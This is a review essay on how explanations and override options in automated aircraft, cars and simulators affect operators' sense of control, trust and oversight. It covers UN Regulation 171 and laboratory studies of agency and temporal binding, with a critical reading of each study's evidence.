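# Explanations and override options in highly automated systems: effects on operators' sense of control, trust and oversight

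## What can the operator of a highly automated system see, approve and refuse?

Airliners, ships, trains, power stations and a growing number of cars contain machines that make and carry out plans while a person watches. This person, the operator, may be a pilot, a driver, a ship's officer or a controller at a desk. Designers keep the operator involved mainly through explanations and override options. An explanation is information about what the machine is about to do, why, the outcome it predicts or how confident it is. An override option lets the operator reject, change or stop an action that the machine plans or has begun. Researchers have tested both, mostly in simulators and laboratories, and have studied how much control operators feel they have, how much they trust the system and how well they stop its mistakes. These three outcomes are easy to confuse, and it is important to distinguish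 them.

### Supervising instead of doing

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how supervisory control works on a modern flight deck. The pilot enters headings, altitudes and routes into one layer of computers, which passes commands to a second layer that works the control surfaces and engines. Pilots fly by hand mainly during take-off and landing. Following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, Olson gives the human five jobs: planning what the machine should do, "teaching" it by entering instructions, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result.

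With this change, Olson reports, wrong control actions have become rarer and failures to act when action was needed have become more common. Part of the reason is that humans are poor at watching for rare events. Pilots of highly automated aircraft also tend to stop scanning all the instruments and check only the indications that should confirm what they already expect, so they miss unexpected changes. For example, some flight computers delete every altitude restriction on the approach when the crew selects a different runway, and pilots often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page where the error was visible still failed to spot it among rows of similar numbers.

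People who no longer act for themselves lose track of the situation and take over late or badly when they have to. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crew approaching Strasbourg meant to set a glide path of about three degrees, but in the active mode the same entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

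### From advice to interruption

How much an operator can do about a bad plan depends on how much authority the designer has left them. For example, a car that steers and brakes itself on a motorway under the driver's supervision might calculate that leaving at the next exit and rejoining further on would save time.

When the system only gives advice, the screen shows the alternative route and the car stays on the motorway unless the driver steers off it, so the driver can ignore the advice by doing nothing.

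Under management by consent, the car takes the exit only if the driver presses a button, so doing nothing counts as refusal. Pilots in simulator experiments have still approved faulty plans under this arrangement, so it may be a weaker safeguard than it looks.

Under management by exception, the system acts unless the operator objects. If the car announces that it will leave the motorway in ten seconds, the driver has that long to notice the message, understand it, judge the plan and stop it if necessary. A distracted driver would therefore leave the motorway, whereas under management by consent the car would stay on it because the driver had not approved the exit. Which outcome is safer depends on the danger. If a crash has blocked the road ahead, staying on the motorway may be worse.

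A driver may also be able to adjust the plan, for instance by accepting the detour but choosing a later exit. This gives the driver more influence over the plan than approving or refusing it, but it also requires more understanding, because the driver has to know which part is wrong. Designers can add this option to either consent or exception.

The last possibility is to interrupt the action after it has begun, as when the driver brakes or grabs the wheel with the car already on the slip road. Some options are gone by then, and stopping a manoeuvre halfway can be more dangerous than finishing it or never starting. The operator also needs a way to interrupt that works and that they can find. At Nagoya in April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 accidentally engaged the go-around mode. The autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots tried to land, and the design at the time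 did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. They could have disengaged the autopilot but, as Olson recounts, never worked out that this was the remedy. The crash killed 264 people.

Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale for such arrangements in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The version that textbooks usually reprint has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help (level 1) to one that decides everything and ignores the human (level 10).

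| Form of authority | If the operator does nothing | Nearest level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The plan lapses | 2 to 4: the computer offers options, narrows them or suggests one |
| Management by consent | The plan lapses | 5: the computer acts if the human approves |
| Management by exception, with a time limit | The system acts when time runs out | 6: the human has a limited time to veto |
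| Adjustment of a plan | Depends on whether consent or exception applies | None of its own |
| Interruption after the start | The system finishes the action | 7 and above, if a means of stopping exists |

The match is only approximate at the bottom of the table because the scale combines who decides with what the human is told. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in whether the computer reports its action always, on request, or when its own program calls for a report. It helps to treat information separately, because an operator can have a full veto over a plan that comes with no reasons, or receive a full account of a plan that nobody can stop.

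### What an explanation contains

In the motorway example, an explanation might include up to four kinds of information: the current action ("taking the next exit"), the reason for it ("lane closed in six kilometres"), a prediction ("arrival nine minutes earlier, twelve kilometres on a country road") and an indication of confidence ("closure report is forty minutes old").

One widely used ordering of these is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Transparency here means the degree to which an interface shows a system's state, reasons and predictions. The model borrows its structure from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then grasps what they mean, then projects what will happen next. Boyce, Chen and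 colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, set out the three levels that result:

- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind its choice, including the constraints of the surroundings.
- Level 3 covers the predicted future state and the uncertainty attached to it.

The levels describe kinds of information, and a display that includes more of them is not necessarily better. In the laboratory's own experiment, Boyce and colleagues had 45 students monitor a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. One group saw only the vehicle's current status, another saw status and reasoning, and a third also saw projections and uncertainty. The researchers expected both understanding and trust to rise with each addition. The groups did not differ significantly in their answers to questions about the situation. On one of the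 trust questionnaires, trust rose over the session only in the group that saw status and reasoning. With so few participants per group, the experiment may have missed small differences.

How an explanation helps the driver also depends on the form of authority. If the screen shows only "new route available", the driver can judge the plan only by whether they would have chosen it. If it adds that a lane is closed ahead, a driver who has just heard on the radio that the lane has reopened can catch the mistake. Under advice or consent, there is usually time to make that comparison. Under management by exception, reading a longer explanation leaves less of the ten seconds to object. A driver who wants to adjust the route needs a prediction to tell that the country road is the part to avoid. Once the car is on the slip road, it is too late to read much, but an earlier explanation still helps because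 it tells the driver that the swerve to the right is planned and not a malfunction.

### Trust, reliance and control

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Boyce and colleagues and many others use this definition. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude such as trust, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The resulting behaviour is reliance, which means leaving a task or decision to the system.

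Trust and reliance can easily differ. A driver may trust the route planner but reject a detour because they want to stop at the next service station. Another may distrust it but be so busy with a lorry alongside that the ten seconds for rejecting the detour run out. A log would record the second driver as relying on the system. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on as other factors that change reliance without changing trust.

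Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley use the terms misuse and disuse for two ways that reliance on automation can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation that is not fit for the job. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers.

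Misuse often stems from overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and disuse often stems from distrust, which is trust that falls short of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Lee and See add two concepts, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in reliability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions, so that a driver might trust the car's steering but doubt its traffic data. To tell whether a rise in trust in an experiment is an improvement, one has to know how capable the system was.

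An operator's sense of control can differ from their actual control. The sense of control, also called the sense of agency, is the experience of causing or steering what happens. Researchers ask people about it directly or infer it from temporal binding, the tendency to judge the interval between one's own action and its effect as shorter than it was. Actual control is the influence the operator has on the outcome. Suppose the car in the example would take the exit whether or not the driver pressed "accept". A driver who presses it may well feel in charge of the detour but has no influence on it. A driver can also have control without feeling it, for example by not knowing that a touch of the brake would cancel the manoeuvre. The Nagoya pilots were close to that position, because they could not identify a remedy that was within reach.

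An operator can feel in control and have the power to override the system, yet still oversee it poorly. Good oversight means both rejecting faulty plans and letting sound ones through. A driver who refused every detour would stop all the bad ones, but the route planner would be useless.

### Driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres in UN Regulation No. 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers driver control assistance systems in cars. These systems steer and control speed for long stretches, but the driver must keep watching and stays responsible. The regulation sorts manoeuvres such as lane changes and turns by what has to happen before they start. A driver-initiated manoeuvre starts with the driver's unprompted command. A driver-confirmed manoeuvre is management by consent, because the system proposes it with a visual signal,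 allows enough time for an answer, and must not proceed without confirmation. A system-initiated manoeuvre is management by exception, because the driver need only have "sufficient notice to react".

The driver must be able to override or switch off the system safely at any time, and braking, accelerating, changing gear and steering all count as overriding. Even if the driver has confirmed a manoeuvre, the system must abandon it if something obstructs the target lane or the reason for the manoeuvre no longer applies. When the car detects a speed limit below its current maximum, it must adopt the lower limit automatically, though a manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject such changes first.

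The motorway example closely resembles a product on sale. BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic* (2025) announced approval under the regulation for the iX3, whose drivers can take their hands off the wheel on motorways and start overtaking by glancing at the wing mirror. BMW Group says that, with route guidance on, the car suggests a lane change ahead of motorway junctions and exits, and the driver confirms it.

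The original regulation named system-initiated manoeuvres but left the paragraph for their specific requirements empty, marked "Reserved". The 01 series of amendments filled that gap. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) proposal for the series also let systems skip some of their requests to put hands on the wheel. The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no country objected (United Nations, 2025). UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) record the adoption of a further set, the 02 series. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) proposal for that series would extend system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways and to phases when the system is not asking for hands on the wheel. If the same six-month period applies, the 02 series can take effect in December 2026 at the earliest, and more probably early in 2027, so the 01 series is very likely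 still the newest text in force.

Much of the safety case depends on the driver. The regulation's introduction accepts that systems may not follow every country's traffic rules when they propose or start manoeuvres, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. It also warns that the better a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it, and acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind. *Briefing* (2026), from the campaign group the European Transport Safety Council, argues that drivers have little or no chance to override a system-initiated manoeuvre at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings unless their foot is already on the brake.

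Government representatives also raised doubts when the working party discussed the 02 series in January 2026. China's representative asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each series adds new uses and is not meant to fix safety defects, which left the question open. According to UNECE, Norway's representative feared that longer hands-off phases and more system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assistance too close to automated driving.

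In a separate decision that may come sooner, EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). ETSC wrote in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (April 2026) that approval could permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. On such roads, ETSC says, the 02 series would allow system-initiated manoeuvres only while the driver's hands stay on the wheel.

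## How is the sense of control measured, and what does automation do to it?

The safety case for supervised driving assumes that drivers stay involved. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) argue that people who feel less in control of a machine tend to disengage from it, and that this may partly explain why operators who are out of the loop notice faults late. Testing this idea requires measuring how much in control people feel. Psychologists mainly use two methods, which do not always give the same results.

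### Ratings and temporal binding

The direct way to measure the sense of control is to have participants answer a question such as "how much control did you feel you had?" after each trial, on a scale that often runs from 1 to 7. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes two weaknesses of such ratings. People have to think back over what they did, which leaves room for bias. Participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions also tend to give each one a different rating, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

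Temporal binding is used to measure the sense of control without asking participants about it. Suppose a participant presses a key, a tone sounds 750 ms later, and the participant judges that the gap lasted 600 ms. Binding is the judged interval minus the real one, here 600 − 750 = −150 ms. Researchers infer a stronger sense of control from a more negative figure. They base this inference on a 2002 experiment by Patrick Haggard and colleagues, in which participants perceived voluntary key presses and their tones as closer together in time, but perceived muscle twitches triggered by a magnetic pulse to the brain as further from the tone.

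The −150 ms error is hard to interpret by itself, because people misjudge short intervals even when they take no action. If the same participant hears a computer play two tones 750 ms apart and judges the gap to be 680 ms, the error is −70 ms. Only the remaining −80 ms can be due to pressing the key. Much of the dispute over temporal binding is about which baseline to subtract.

In Haggard's original method, participants watch a hand sweep rapidly round a clock face and report where it stood when they pressed the key or heard the tone. Researchers compare these reports with those for a press or a tone that occurs alone. This comparison shows separately how far the press seems to shift towards the tone and the tone towards the press, whereas an interval estimate gives only the combined effect. But interval estimates are easier to fit into a realistic task because participants do not have to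 watch a clock.

### Less control at each step of automation

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Their 13 participants, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, had no particular expertise in flying. They watched an aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in its way. To avoid it, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, dial it in and press a button to engage it. In one condition the participant did all three steps. In the second the computer chose the heading, in the third it also dialled it in, and in the last it did everything while the participant watched.

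A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after engagement told participants whether they had avoided the conflict, and they estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each additional step that the computer took over, participants judged the delay to be longer and gave lower ratings. Within each person, the two measures were strongly correlated, averaging −0.84, although each correlation was based on only four data points.

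The third condition resembles management by consent, since the machine prepares the manoeuvre and waits for a button press. Participants felt less control there than when they had chosen the heading themselves, but more than when they only watched. They pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, yet their sense of control differed between those three, so it also depended on what they had done beforehand.

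The experiment was small, and automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay. Participants also knew which steps they had carried out, so the falling ratings may partly reflect that knowledge. Under full automation they pressed no button and timed from a light and a sound instead, so this condition differed from the others in more than its level of automation.

### Assistance that makes people feel more in control

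Assistance can also have the opposite effect. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had 17 students use the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 ms after each press. In half the trials, once the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored any press that would have turned it away. Nobody told the students. After each trial, they rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

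At the two longer delays, the students finished faster with assistance and felt more in control, even though the computer discarded about 44 and 50 per cent of their key presses. Only one student noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot moved toward the square. At the 100 ms delay, assistance did not significantly change speed or ratings of control.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of assistance in finer steps. In each of two experiments, 30 participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar while the computer reduced the error shown on the screen by a fixed percentage. At 90 per cent assistance, a cursor steered 100 pixels off centre appeared only 10 pixels off. At 100 per cent, the joystick had no effect. Participants did not know about the assistance, and the cursor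 disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second.

| Assistance | Rated control, compared with no assistance | Rated performance, compared with no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

Rated performance continued to rise overall as assistance increased and was highest under full automation. Rated control under full automation was about as low as in a condition where the computer enlarged every error by 66 per cent.

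With 90 per cent assistance, people reported about as much control as with none, although only a tenth of their own error reached the screen. Their sense of control clearly differed from their actual control. The 90 per cent threshold applies to this particular cursor. Ueda and colleagues suggest that it may be higher for a vehicle such as a tanker, which responds so slowly that its operator finds it hard to predict the result of a command.

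### Taking credit for good results

The comparator model is the best-known theory of how the sense of agency arises. In this model, the brain predicts what people should see, hear or feel when they move, and compares the prediction with what they actually sense. A match produces the feeling of control and a mismatch weakens it. This explains why the students felt less in control of a dot that responded late, but not why they felt more in control when the computer ignored half their commands.

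Wen and colleagues propose that people also judge their control by their success, which the paper calls goal-directed inference. People expect someone in control of the dot to get it into the square, so those who get it there quickly conclude that they were in control. The paper's statistical model gives this idea weak support. Assistance was related to ratings only through better performance, which fits the idea, but a fuller version of the model fitted the data badly.

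Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) tested this more directly in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*. Participants steered a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. Reaching it while it was white counted as success and while it was blue as failure, so steering felt almost the same in successful and failed trials. Participants still reported more control after successes, even though the result depended largely on luck.

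Cue integration theory combines the two accounts. It holds that people weigh several kinds of evidence about whether they caused something, and rely most on whichever is most reliable at the time. They give a good result a lot of weight when the link between hand and cursor is hard to follow, but the mismatch outweighs it when the cursor plainly goes somewhere the hand did not send it. That would explain the fall at 95 per cent assistance, and in a later analysis of their own data Ueda and colleagues found that control ratings fell as the gap between the displayed cursor and the participant's steering grew. The theory also predicts that success should matter little when the dot responds after only 100 ms, and it did not raise ratings there. But assistance barely improved performance at that delay, so there was little extra success that could have raised them.

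The feeling of control also depends on what happens before the action. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (2017) reports that participants' judgements of agency fell when selecting an action was made harder, for example by an ambiguous stimulus. According to Pagliari and colleagues, people also feel more agency when they have more alternatives to choose from. This could explain the flight-simulator result, since choosing the heading was the first task the computer took over, whereas people in the dot and cursor tasks kept choosing and making movements.

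Assistance can raise the sense of control even when people know about it. Wen and colleagues report in their review that another group found this when it repeated the dot experiment. The form of the help seems to matter more. In a driving simulator that corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road, drivers felt less control than in manual driving, probably because they could easily detect the correction. Operators of a remote-controlled construction machine kept a strong sense of control when the system blended their own path with an ideal one, but not when it steered for the goal itself.

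An operator who supervises a machine's plans is more like the participants in the flight simulator than like someone holding a joystick. The operator makes no continuous movements to take credit for, and the machine's contribution is obvious. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that explanations could restore some of the lost sense of control, and other researchers have since tested this idea.

### The 2025 study of automation and risk-taking

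If automation changes how much control people feel they have, it might also change how they behave. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) studied this with a game in which each pump of a balloon earns a little money, but the player loses the money for that balloon if it bursts. They measured risk-taking as the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

In the first experiment, 55 students averaged 17.0 pumps when they inflated the balloon by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped until they stopped it. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation made people more cautious. But the automated balloon kept growing if the player did nothing, whereas the manual one stayed the same size, so students may have stopped early to allow for their own reaction time.

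The second experiment, with 43 students, avoided this problem because the computer did the pumping in every condition. Only the start differed:

- With high automation, the balloon started by itself.
- With medium automation, the student pressed a specified key within two seconds of a cue.
- With low automation, the student pressed a specified key at a time of their choosing.
- With no automation, the student pressed any key at any time.

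Students' average ratings of control on a seven-point scale were 3.8 with high automation, 4.1 with medium, 4.6 with low and 5.1 with none. This repeated the graded fall seen in the flight simulator, with a larger sample and a very different task. Risk-taking varied much less. Students averaged 20.5 pumps with high automation, 21.2 with medium and 21.7 with low, and the average with no automation did not differ significantly from any of these.

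Chen and Zhang then used a mediation analysis to separate the part of automation's effect on risk-taking that passes through the control rating from the rest. They estimated how far the rating falls as automation increases, and how many extra pumps go with a higher rating at the same level of automation. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, which was −0.44 pumps (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.36). The remaining direct effect was not significant, and Chen and Zhang conclude that the sense of agency completely mediates the effect of automation on risk-taking.

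The analysis cannot establish that the sense of control affected how much students pumped. The researchers varied automation but only measured the sense of control, so something else, such as attention, could have influenced both the ratings and the pumping. Students also gave their ratings after the balloon had stopped growing, so the influence could run the other way. Earning a good sum might have made them feel more in control, as a lucky success did for Oishi's participants. The researchers also pooled trials from all the students, so the link could arise simply because some students tend both to give high ratings and to pump a lot. Treating repeated trials from one person as independent also makes the confidence interval too narrow. A better test would change the sense of control while keeping the automation the same.

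A third experiment gave 51 students a warning light that appeared on 80, 50 or 20 per cent of trials. The more dependable the warning, the more control they felt and the more they pumped. Here the direct effect of reliability was 2.14 pumps, about four times its indirect effect through the sense of control. That is unsurprising, since a dependable warning makes it reasonable to pump for longer. Chen and Zhang also cite a 2023 study by Vantrepotte and colleagues in which operators instead felt more agency with a less reliable system. Chen and Zhang suspect the results differ because that system gave false alarms while theirs sometimes failed to warn, but they did not test this.

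### Does temporal binding measure the sense of control?

Critics argue that temporal binding shows only that people expect one event to cause or predict another. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to compare participants who pressed a button with participants who watched a virtual hand press it. They found equally strong binding in both cases, although watching involved no intentional action. They interpret this to mean that people perceive two events as closer together in time when they believe one caused the other, regardless of who acts.

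In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) separated intention from movement. In one condition participants pressed a key, and in another the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down on it. In a third, participants observed two outside events without moving. A signal announced the first event in every condition to make it about equally predictable across them. The outcome was a tone in one experiment and a light in the other, with 43 participants in each.

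Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) replied for the defenders in *Intentional binding*, repeating the virtual-hand experiment three times with 26 participants each. They found stronger binding for real presses every time. Both teams' average estimates, in milliseconds, were as follows.

| Experiment | Participant presses | Experimenter pushes finger, or participant watches virtual hand | Outside events, or button moves by itself |
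|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 | 303 | 336 |
| Kong and colleagues, light | 245 | 238 | 274 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, first | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, second | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, third | 378 | 410 | 411 |

People in Kong's experiments underestimated the intervals, which averaged 450 ms, even when they did nothing. Finger movement shortened their estimates further, but making the movement intentionally had no clear additional effect. The evidence for such an effect was inconclusive with the tone and favoured no difference with the light.

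Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention does drive binding. They had expected to explain the earlier finding of equal binding by people's tendency to pull their estimates towards the average interval, but their own comparison did not confirm this. They now suspect that the original study tracked hand movements less precisely. Their results cast real doubt on the earlier finding, but they do not establish that intention drives binding, because participants who watched the virtual hand kept their own hand still. The difference could come as easily from moving as from intending to move, and only Kong's comparison holds movement constant.

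Shifts in attention may distort the times people report with the clock method. Cao (2024), in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment*, tracked attention by asking participants to detect faint marks around the clock face. Their attention reached the clock's rim before a tone that followed their own key press, but only after a tone that came without warning. People tend to report the hand as being where they are attending, which would make a self-caused tone seem earlier. In another experiment, the difference in timing disappeared when a vibration on the finger gave the same advance warning as a key press. A review of the method by Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), *Decoding time from space*, describes further distortions, including a tendency to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was.

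These findings about the clock do not directly undermine the flight-simulator experiment, which used interval estimates. But that experiment's results are puzzling because automation affected estimates at delays of 1,500 and 2,250 ms but not at 750 ms. *Common intentional binding effects across diverse sensory modalities in touch-free voluntary actions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, found binding at 250 ms but none at 550 or 850 ms. The longer estimates under automation may reflect a weaker belief that one's own action caused the outcome, or a change in attention. Ratings, which fell in both the flight simulator and the balloon game, are therefore stronger evidence that automation reduces the sense of control.

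Even if binding reflects agency on average, it may be of little use for judging an individual operator. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* examined two datasets that showed the expected effect at the group level. In one, 15 of 35 participants had an average shift in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome, as did 11 of 20 in the other.

### What applied studies use instead

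Temporal binding is especially hard to use in driving. The method needs a single action and a delayed effect, but drivers steer continuously and expect the car to respond at once. Adding a delay would disturb the driving, and the estimates are so noisy that researchers need many trials. Wen and colleagues therefore consider ratings after each drive more practical for measuring the overall sense of control. Vehicle researchers also use questionnaires on perceived control. Neither method shows how the feeling changes from moment to moment, and stopping a driver to ask would interrupt the task.

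The same review suggests measuring the sense of control continuously by recording brain activity, eye movements or the driver's use of the wheel and pedals. Brain responses to a sound, for instance, tend to be weaker when people have caused the sound themselves, and people pay more attention to objects they can control. But all these signals also have other causes. For example, a driver may look away from the road because they no longer feel in control, or because they trust the system. The review also proposes introducing a small disturbance to see whether the driver corrects it, on the assumption that only someone who still feels in control and is monitoring the car will respond.

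## Do explanations make operators feel more in control?

An operator who watches a machine carry out its own plan has no intention of their own to compare with the result. Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations can partly make up for this. An operator who knows the machine's goal can predict what happens next and, as in the comparator model, feel more in control when the prediction comes true. On this account, feeling more in control makes the operator more willing to accept the system.

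An explanation by itself gives the operator no extra influence, so the added feeling of control may be an illusion. Pagliari and colleagues accept that creating such illusions raises ethical questions, but weigh these against the benefit of keeping operators engaged.

Experiments only partly support the proposal that explanations make operators feel more in control. Participants who received reasons rated their control higher in a train simulator and in simulated autonomous driving. Ratings did not rise in a simulated rescue, and a detailed rationale slightly weakened business students' feeling that a decision was their own.

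### Announcing the next action

The most basic explanation is an announcement of what the machine will do next. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, added such announcements to an aircraft supervision task in two experiments to test whether people would feel more in control, accept the system more readily and perform better. The announcements improved acceptance and performance. The paper's summary is vaguer about the sense of control, concluding only that the same principles could help operators keep a high level of it.

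Pagliari and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a weaker sense of control directly makes a system less acceptable. But the experiments varied the announcements, which may have improved acceptance and performance for reasons other than a stronger sense of control. For example, someone who knows the aircraft is about to turn left can check the airspace on that side in time, whether or not they feel in control of the turn.

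### Showing how confident the machine is

Quentin Vantrepotte and colleagues studied a different kind of explanation, in which the machine shows how confident it is in its choice. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), participants had to avoid an obstacle. In some trials they chose the direction themselves, and in others the system imposed one. Participants who could see the system's confidence had a stronger sense of agency, were surer of the decision, performed better and liked the system more.

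Imposing the direction also strengthened the sense of agency, the opposite of the flight-simulator result. The researchers attribute this to the lower mental load of not having to decide. Better performance may also have contributed, as it seems to have when a computer helped students steer a dot.

A follow-up varied how good the system was. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, recruited 40 people and analysed 34, after excluding six whose time estimates bore little relation to the real intervals. Each participant completed 432 trials over two days. A trial went as follows:

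1. A message announced whether the participant or the system would choose.
2. A cloud of dots drifted left or right for 800 ms among other dots that moved at random.
3. The participant pressed an arrow key to avoid the cloud. In forced trials, they had to press the arrow that the computer had already selected.
4. A tone followed, and the participant judged the delay as 250, 750 or 1,250 ms.
5. The participant rated how likely the choice was to be correct, and in forced trials how far they agreed with it, and then saw whether it was correct.

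In half the trials, the system showed its confidence in each direction on a scale up to 100. Of the system's three versions, one made more mistakes than the participants, one did about as well, and one did better.

Vantrepotte and colleagues used only temporal binding to measure the sense of control. They did not ask participants how much control they felt, because they feared that people who had just reported feeling in control would then rate the system more favourably to be consistent. The conclusions therefore depend on a measure whose meaning psychologists dispute.

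The table shows average binding in milliseconds, with more negative values again taken as a stronger sense of control. The values come directly from the paper, except those marked with an asterisk, which were calculated from its other averages. This is possible because each condition had the same number of trials.

| Trials | Confidence shown | Confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Least reliable system | −184 | −134* |
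| Medium system | −146* | −147* |
| Most reliable system | −121 | −134* |
| Participant chose | −153* | −121 |
| System chose | −147* | −156 |
| All trials | −150* | −138* |

(The paper prints the −121 for the most reliable system without its minus sign, but the other averages fit only if the value is negative.)

Vantrepotte and colleagues found that showing the confidence figure had no significant overall effect on binding, with an average difference of only 12 ms. The figure's effect depended on how reliable the system was and on who made the choice. They report in the abstract that the sense of agency was stronger with the more explicable system, but their analysis does not support this as a general claim.

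Showing confidence strengthened binding by about 32 ms when participants chose for themselves, but weakened it by about 9 ms when the system chose. In free trials, the confidence figure served as advice about which key to press, such as 80 for left and 20 for right. Accuracy in these trials rose from 79 to 82 per cent when the figure was visible, though only the most reliable system produced a clear gain. In forced trials, the figure could only explain a choice that participants had to follow. This is closer to the position of an operator who supervises a machine's plan, and the experiment found no sign that the explanation helped in these trials.

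Two other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that binding tracks the feeling of control. When the system hid its confidence, binding was stronger in forced trials than in free ones. If binding does track that feeling, participants felt more in control when they pressed the key the computer had picked than when they picked it themselves. Yet they were more confident in their own choices, rating them 5.9 out of 8 on average against 5.4 for the system's. Vantrepotte and colleagues reply that believing a choice is correct differs from feeling responsible for its outcome. The distinction is fair, but it does not explain why people would feel more responsible for an imposed choice.

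When the system showed its confidence, binding was strongest for the least reliable version. A designer who wanted to maximise binding would therefore choose an error-prone system with a confidence display. However, participants gave the least reliable system an average satisfaction score of 39, compared with 74 for the most reliable one.

Across the three versions, acceptance rose with reliability while binding fell, which also complicates the proposal that explanations make a system more acceptable by strengthening the sense of control. One result does fit the proposal, since the confidence figure significantly raised satisfaction only with the least reliable system, where it also seems to have strengthened binding most. But participants may simply have appreciated a warning from a poor system when its confidence was low.

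The differences in binding are small compared with the response scale. Participants could choose only between answers 500 ms apart, so the largest effect of reliability, an average difference of 63 ms, means they gave the next shorter answer on roughly one more trial in eight.

### Does mental effort explain these results?

Vantrepotte and colleagues attribute their findings to participants' effort. People who work with an unreliable system have to concentrate harder, and this effort strengthens their sense of control. The confidence figure helps them judge when they need to concentrate. Without it, they cannot adjust their effort as well, and their sense of control depends on other things, such as who makes the choice.

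Participants seem to have used the confidence figure to judge the system. In forced trials, they rated how much they agreed with the system's choice. When they could see its confidence, their agreement rose with each increase in the system's reliability, even on hard trials. Without the figure, their ratings on hard trials differed only between the most and least reliable systems.

The link from effort to the sense of control is much less certain. The 2023 experiment did not measure effort. Response times varied with reliability, but the researchers consider this weak evidence because they had not asked participants to respond quickly.

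If effort strengthens binding, binding should be stronger when the dots are difficult to read, so comparing easy and hard trials gives an indirect test. In the 2023 experiment, difficulty had no significant overall effect on binding. With the least reliable system, binding was −161 ms on easy trials and −157 ms on hard ones. With the most reliable system, it was −124 ms and −131 ms. The 2022 experiment, by contrast, found a stronger sense of agency on harder trials.

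The earlier experiment also raises a difficulty for the effort account. Participants rated how much mental control they had used. Vantrepotte and colleagues report that harder trials raised both this effort rating and the sense of agency, as the account predicts. But showing the system's confidence lowered the effort rating and strengthened the sense of agency. Effort therefore cannot be the only way explanations affect the feeling of control, and in that experiment the lower effort would have weakened it.

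The forced trials also fit this account poorly. Pressing a preselected arrow should take less effort than deciding, yet when no confidence figure was shown, it produced stronger binding. One possible reply is that participants still had to watch the dots carefully because they had to rate the system's choice afterwards.

Another possible explanation is attention, which does not involve the sense of control. A participant who is still wondering whether an unreliable system chose correctly has less attention left for timing the tone, and may therefore judge the delay to be shorter. To separate this possibility from the effort account, researchers would need to measure both effort and participants' reported sense of control in the same experiment. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest using effort ratings or eye tracking in future work.

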